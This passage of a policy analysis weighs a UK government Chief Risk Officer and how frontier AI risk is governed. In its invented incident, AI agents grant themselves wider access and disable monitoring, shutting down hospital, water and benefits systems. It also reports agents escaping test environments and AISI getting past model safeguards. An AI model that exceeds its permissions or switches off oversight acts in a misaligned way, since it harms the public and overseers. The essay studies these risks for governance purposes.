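The criticism about expertise and information is the most serious one for a government CRO, since the Civil Contingencies Secretariat missed the same danger as the health department. Ord answers that the CRO's office and the institute would each make their own assessments, which is better than relying on what departments report. But an office of eleven people covering every national risk would struggle to win an argument about viruses with the Department of Health, and would need to borrow outside specialists.

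### From a bank to a government

Bank CROs exist largely to restrain people who are paid to take risks, such as traders who can earn a bonus from a bet that may ruin the bank years later. Before Covid, the health department planned only for flu and neglected a risk it could have prepared for, but its officials had no bonus to gain from doing so. Even if a strong CRO does stop traders from gambling, one in government may not be able to make a busy department pay attention to a risk it would rather ignore.

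The same difference weakens some of the evidence against CROs. A government CRO would have no trading profits to maximise, so Pernell's first explanation hardly applies. Organizational licensing is a more plausible danger, because a department may watch pandemics less closely if it knows a CRO is watching them. Advocates reply that departments would remain responsible for their risks and keep their own specialist units. But the banks' trading desks also remained responsible for their risks, so formal responsibility may not be enough to prevent the problem.

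It would also be much harder to find out whether a government CRO worked than whether a bank's did. Researchers can observe a bank's share price every day and compare it with dozens of others. The UK has one government, and disasters on the scale of Covid are rare. An excellent CRO could work for twenty years without visible results, so a bad one could look just as successful until the next pandemic. Parliament would have to judge the post by more immediate signs, such as whether departments had fixed the weaknesses the CRO found in their plans.

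Experience in other governments is of limited help in judging the proposal. In 2016 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to adopt enterprise risk management, and some agencies have a CRO, but their job differs from the one proposed for Britain. The Government Actuary's Department distinguishes "internal" risks, which threaten a government's own operations and policies, from "external" risks, which threaten the country. An agency's CRO deals mainly with internal risks, such as fraud or a failed computer system. Evidence that such officers succeed would therefore not show that one official could improve a whole country's preparations for a pandemic.

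### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In 2022, the Government Actuary's Department noted that supporters of a CRO disagreed about what the job should be. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, wanted someone to look for risks that cut across government and get them resolved. The Lords wanted someone to set standards and audit. In both versions, each department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for the department's spending, would remain responsible for managing its risks.

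The department thought a CRO could help keep attention on the subject, and might oversee work with insurers on risks too large for the private sector to bear alone. But it listed questions that no official could settle: which risks the country should prepare for, how much resilience it is willing to pay for, and who should pay.

These questions are easier for a company. Its board can compare most risks in money, and if the board decides to accept less risk, the chief executive can make every division comply. A government has no measure like profit for comparing a flood barrier with a hospital. Its ministers have different priorities, and they all face an election within five years, before many of the benefits of preparing for a disaster would come.

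The best reply is that governments already make these choices, often without admitting it. When British planners chose the 1918 flu as their worst case, they were deciding in a technical document how much risk to accept. A CRO could have put that choice to ministers openly, with an estimate of what more protection would cost. This is a good argument for the post, but the benefit is smaller than the one originally proposed, since ministers might see the estimate and still accept the risk.

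A permanent official could also outlast several governments, which would help with risks that build up over decades. But the official would still need political support, which can disappear in a reshuffle.

### Holding a minister to account

A CRO who held ministers to account would nearly reverse the normal relationship in Britain, where civil servants answer to ministers. In a company, the chief executive can dismiss a division head who ignores the CRO. In government, the Cabinet Secretary cannot dismiss a minister, and a prime minister is unlikely to do so over a weak plan for a solar storm. A minister can ignore the CRO's private complaints and object to public ones as political interference by an unelected official.

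Advocates could answer that holding someone to account need only mean making them explain themselves. British accounting officers already have a power of this kind. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer considers poor value, the officer can ask for a written direction, which the government normally publishes. The minister still decides, but everyone can see who made the decision. A CRO could have a similar right to demand a published answer when a department refuses to fix a serious weakness, with an exception for secret material.

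This would deal with most of the constitutional objection and give the CRO more influence than a general duty to hold ministers to account would. It would not help with a minister who is happy to publish a bad answer, but Parliament and the press would at least have that answer to criticise.

### The auditor who chairs the committee

Ord's working paper proposes that the head of the institute both audit the CRO and chair the committee that supervises the CRO. If that committee told the CRO to concentrate on biological threats and the electricity grid then failed, the head of the institute would have to investigate the consequences of an instruction they had helped give.

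The arrangement has some merit, because the head of the institute would know the subject well and would not depend on ministers for promotion. The finding by Aebi and colleagues also supports having a CRO report to someone outside the executive, though it is based on only seven banks. But the CRO could instead report to the parliamentary chair that *Future Proof* allows, who would also be independent. The institute, as auditor, would then be free to criticise both the CRO and the chair.

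## Whether AI risk needs a single accountable official

### What the 2021 design gave AI

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, more than half of his total for all risks. His scheme gave AI only five permanent posts: three in the business department's unit, one AI policy official in the CRO's office and one AI expert in the independent institute. Together they would cost about £418,000 a year, less than the biological security unit alone.

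More than half of the money for first actions, however, would go to AI. Ord wanted to spend £570,000 a year on six experts who would track progress in AI. The remaining £1.62 million for AI would mostly pay for sixteen AI specialists in departments and regulators, and two officials to run a scheme for bringing in outside experts. He also suggested free computing power for safety researchers but did not estimate the cost.

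Nearly all of this was meant to address a shortage of technical expertise, which Ord described as "sorely lacking" in government. The shortage has since eased a good deal. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. Ord's scheme had 29 AI posts in all, including those for first actions.

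More money is also available now. The latest Budget committed £500 million to AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That is about sixty times the yearly cost of Ord's whole scheme, though much of the money may go to cyber defence.

The government therefore no longer needs a CRO to bring in AI experts. But in a written answer of April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan described AISI's job as building up evidence to inform the government's decisions. That job gives AISI no power to tell departments what to do.

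### Who owns the risk now

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI policy until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished it. He moved AI strategy, AISI and the adoption of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Science and innovation went to the business department, and online safety and digital services went to the culture department.

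By December 2026 responsibility for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, looked like this:

| Who | What they do about frontier AI | Place in the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Chairs a new cabinet committee on AI; receives reports from an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance | Takes the final decisions |
| Minister for AI | Leads on policy, with a seat at the cabinet table | First line |
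| Cabinet Office | Runs AI strategy and promotes AI in the civil service | First line |
| AISI | Tests models and advises ministers | Expert support for the first line |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Receives reports of cyber attacks and helps plan for AI incidents | Expert support for the first line |
| Other departments | Prepare their own services and sectors | First line |

The Cabinet Office is now the nearest thing to a lead department for frontier AI, and it also houses the Head of Resilience. If the government promoted that official to CRO without changing the reporting lines, the CRO would be checking their own department's work. This makes CLTR's demand for a second reporting line outside government more important for AI than it was for pandemics.

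The government calls AISI's testing independent, and AISI is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but not of ministers. It also examines the models rather than the government's plans for coping with them. AISI therefore can't serve as the third line.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms the government had for coordinating preparations across departments for a loss of control over AI. Narayan's reply of March 2026, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, began with AISI's research. Seven months later the government was still working out how to respond to such an event.

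### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October Narayan announced measures against AI risks. The most concrete was the extension of a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. He also said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to keep its pre-release access to models.

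Another measure was a planned specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could play out "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the culture department were still developing plans for the capability.

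Narayan was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. He left the details for later, but the changes might address near-miss reporting and AI systems that evade human oversight.

In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good argument for having AISI, but the factory inspectors had laws to enforce, while AISI still has to negotiate access to new models.

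All of this should help the people who own the risk to manage it, but none of the October measures gave anyone outside the responsible departments the job of checking whether those departments' plans were good enough.

### The case for an overseer

Ord, CLTR and the Lords committee all proposed a CRO for all risks, not just AI. Ord wrote that the remit must be "the full breadth of the risk portfolio". The case for putting AI under a CRO therefore rests mostly on the general argument for a CRO, with some support from people who were writing about other subjects.

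One argument for a single official is that AI's harms cross departmental boundaries. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but no single body coordinates them, which leaves gaps. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its finding supports a CRO for extreme risks only indirectly.

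Dunlop made a similar complaint about Whitehall in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government. She argued that spreading DSIT's work across three other departments would make coordination much harder, and pointed out that the Minister for AI now had responsibilities in two of them. She would have kept DSIT. Since it was gone, she wanted Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities, but she did not ask for a CRO.

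The accountability argument for a CRO is harder to rebut than the coordination argument. Burnham's new cabinet committee would probably coordinate departments better than a CRO, because a prime minister, unlike an official, can settle disputes between them.

A department that promotes a technology may underrate its dangers. Lord Harris's worry about departments growing too close to industry applies more clearly to AI policy since the reorganisation of July 2026. The AI Taskforce is charged with unlocking AI's opportunities for growth, and the Cabinet Office is responsible both for getting the civil service to use AI and for AISI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government's approach had concentrated on growth, though it credited ministers with important steps on national security.

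This does not prove that anyone has played down a risk, and Burnham has recently done the opposite. On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations".

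Burnham published the letter that afternoon and announced the cabinet committee. AISI's warning had reached the top of government in a day without a CRO. But Burnham chose to act on it, and another prime minister, or Burnham in a busier week, might not. Under Ord's design, the CRO would have to assign the risk to a minister and then check what the minister did about it.

A better example from the same session is the cyber attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline the week before. Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, and he asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The NCSC had already said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. A CRO should order this kind of review before an attack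 happens. That is an inference from the general proposal, and nobody who has written about the DWP attack seems to have drawn it.

### The case against

A CRO would oversee government departments, but companies build the AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, and nearly all of them concern what the state can require of companies. It found, for example, that Britain has no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. The ten gaps do not include the lack of an overseer inside government.

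CLTR's September 2025 report on AI emergencies also suggests that the main gap may be a lack of legal power over companies. This is somewhat more credible coming from CLTR, which has campaigned for a CRO since 2021 and has no reason to understate the case for one.

In a House of Lords exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand. If the peer's account is right, the government knew of the weaknesses before the launch. A CRO could not have changed the outcome, because the decision to release Fable belonged to Anthropic.

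A CRO might at least press ministers to change the law. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was still examining its institutions and rules and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He gave no date for a decision. A CRO with the right to a published answer could ask for a date, but so can a select committee, and Byrne's report did much the same in public two months later.

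It may also be better to have a senior minister than a senior official. Narayan said that the prime minister gave him a seat at the cabinet table because the government takes AI seriously. A minister can introduce a bill, bargain with the Treasury and call the head of an AI company, who may give a useful answer. This makes a minister better suited than a CRO to leading AI policy. However, Narayan is responsible for managing the risk, so he is badly placed to judge whether he is managing it well. Appointing a minister settles who leads AI policy, which Ord's proposal never disputed.

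A specialist body has a similar advantage over a generalist. The CRO's one AI official would have to question the conclusions of AISI's specialists while depending on them for evidence. The independent institute would also have only one AI expert, which now looks far too few. Applying the three lines seriously to AI would require a much larger team outside government, perhaps drawn from universities, and would cost correspondingly more.

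The last objection is that an office that reviews departmental plans once a year would be too slow for AI, whose risks, according to AISI, changed noticeably within months. No critic of the CRO has made much of this, but it follows from the Cabinet Office's own warning about agents. The objection would be decisive if the CRO ran the emergency response, but Ord's CRO would not do that. It is a reason for the CRO to review plans for AI more often than plans for floods.

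### Chief Risk Officers inside AI companies

Ben Robinson and James Ginns made a separate proposal for CLTR, in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, to put CROs inside the companies that build frontier AI. Schuett, whose paper on the three lines was also about these companies, has argued that they need internal audit functions.

The two kinds of CRO would have little in common beyond the title. A company's CRO deals with risks the company creates, can see its unreleased models and can object to a launch. A government CRO would assess whether the country was ready for what the company released. Britain could have one kind without the other, but it couldn't use one as a substitute for the other.

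The evidence from banks applies more directly to AI companies than to government. A company racing to release a model before its rivals faces pressure similar to that on a trading desk, and a CRO with real status might restrain it. But the discouraging findings apply too, so a company's engineers might worry less about a dangerous model once a colleague is in charge of risk.

Companies with an internal auditor would still need outside checks, because the board decides how to act on the auditor's findings and whether to make them public. One of Burnham's four principles for an international agreement on AI is that independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage risks. Byrne told him at the Liaison Committee that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. There can be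 good security reasons for such redactions, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are justified when the company decides what to redact.

### An incident under both systems

Suppose an IT supplier uses AI agents to maintain software for several hospitals, a water company and the benefits system. All the agents run on one American company's model. After an update, the agents try to clear a backlog of repairs by giving themselves wider access and switching off the monitoring that keeps interrupting them. By morning, without any attacker being involved, the hospitals can't open patient records, the water company can't see what its pumps are doing and benefit payments have stopped. This case is invented, but the business committee reported that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

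Suppose also that one hospital had caught an agent disabling a log a month earlier. Under the arrangements of December 2026, the hospital would probably tell only the supplier, because the government was still considering how near misses should be reported. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it was not yet law. It also would not automatically cover the benefits system, because ministers had promised only to review whether its rules should apply to government services.

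Once the systems failed, the NCSC would look for an attacker and AISI would examine the model. The COBR Unit would bring ministers together, and each department would try to restore its own services. They would do this without a finished plan for incidents involving agents. Their hardest decision would be whether to disconnect the agents in other public services that use the same model and are still working. Disconnecting them would contain the problem but might cause new failures. Each department would probably decide for itself, at least at first. Narayan could ask the developer to withdraw the update but could not order it to.

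Under the three lines, most of the differences would come earlier. A CRO's vulnerability assessment ought to cover how many essential services depend on the same supplier or model. If the number was worrying, the CRO would assign the risk to a minister, presumably Narayan, and make sure that the health, environment and work departments had plans to disconnect the agents and carry on by hand. The independent institute could then test those plans in an exercise.

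| Decision | Arrangements of December 2026 | Three lines of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans for one model failing in several sectors | Each department separately, until the joint plan is ready | A minister chosen by the CRO |
| Whether the hospital reports the near miss | The hospital decides | The health department can require it, if the CRO has pressed for this |
| Whether to disconnect agents that still work | Each department decides, or ministers agree in the crisis | A minister named in advance decides |
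| Whether to withdraw the model | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| Who checks the repairs afterwards | The departments, and any review the prime minister orders | The CRO, and later the institute |

A new law could change the fourth row. It could also require the water company to report near misses, which a CRO could not do. On the day of an incident, the same people would meet with the same powers, but they would waste less time deciding who was in charge.

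The benefit depends on the CRO's staff having already identified the shared supplier as a risk. If they missed the danger, as the Civil Contingencies Secretariat did before Covid, the main difference would be that an institute outside government would investigate, months later, why nobody had asked about the supplier.
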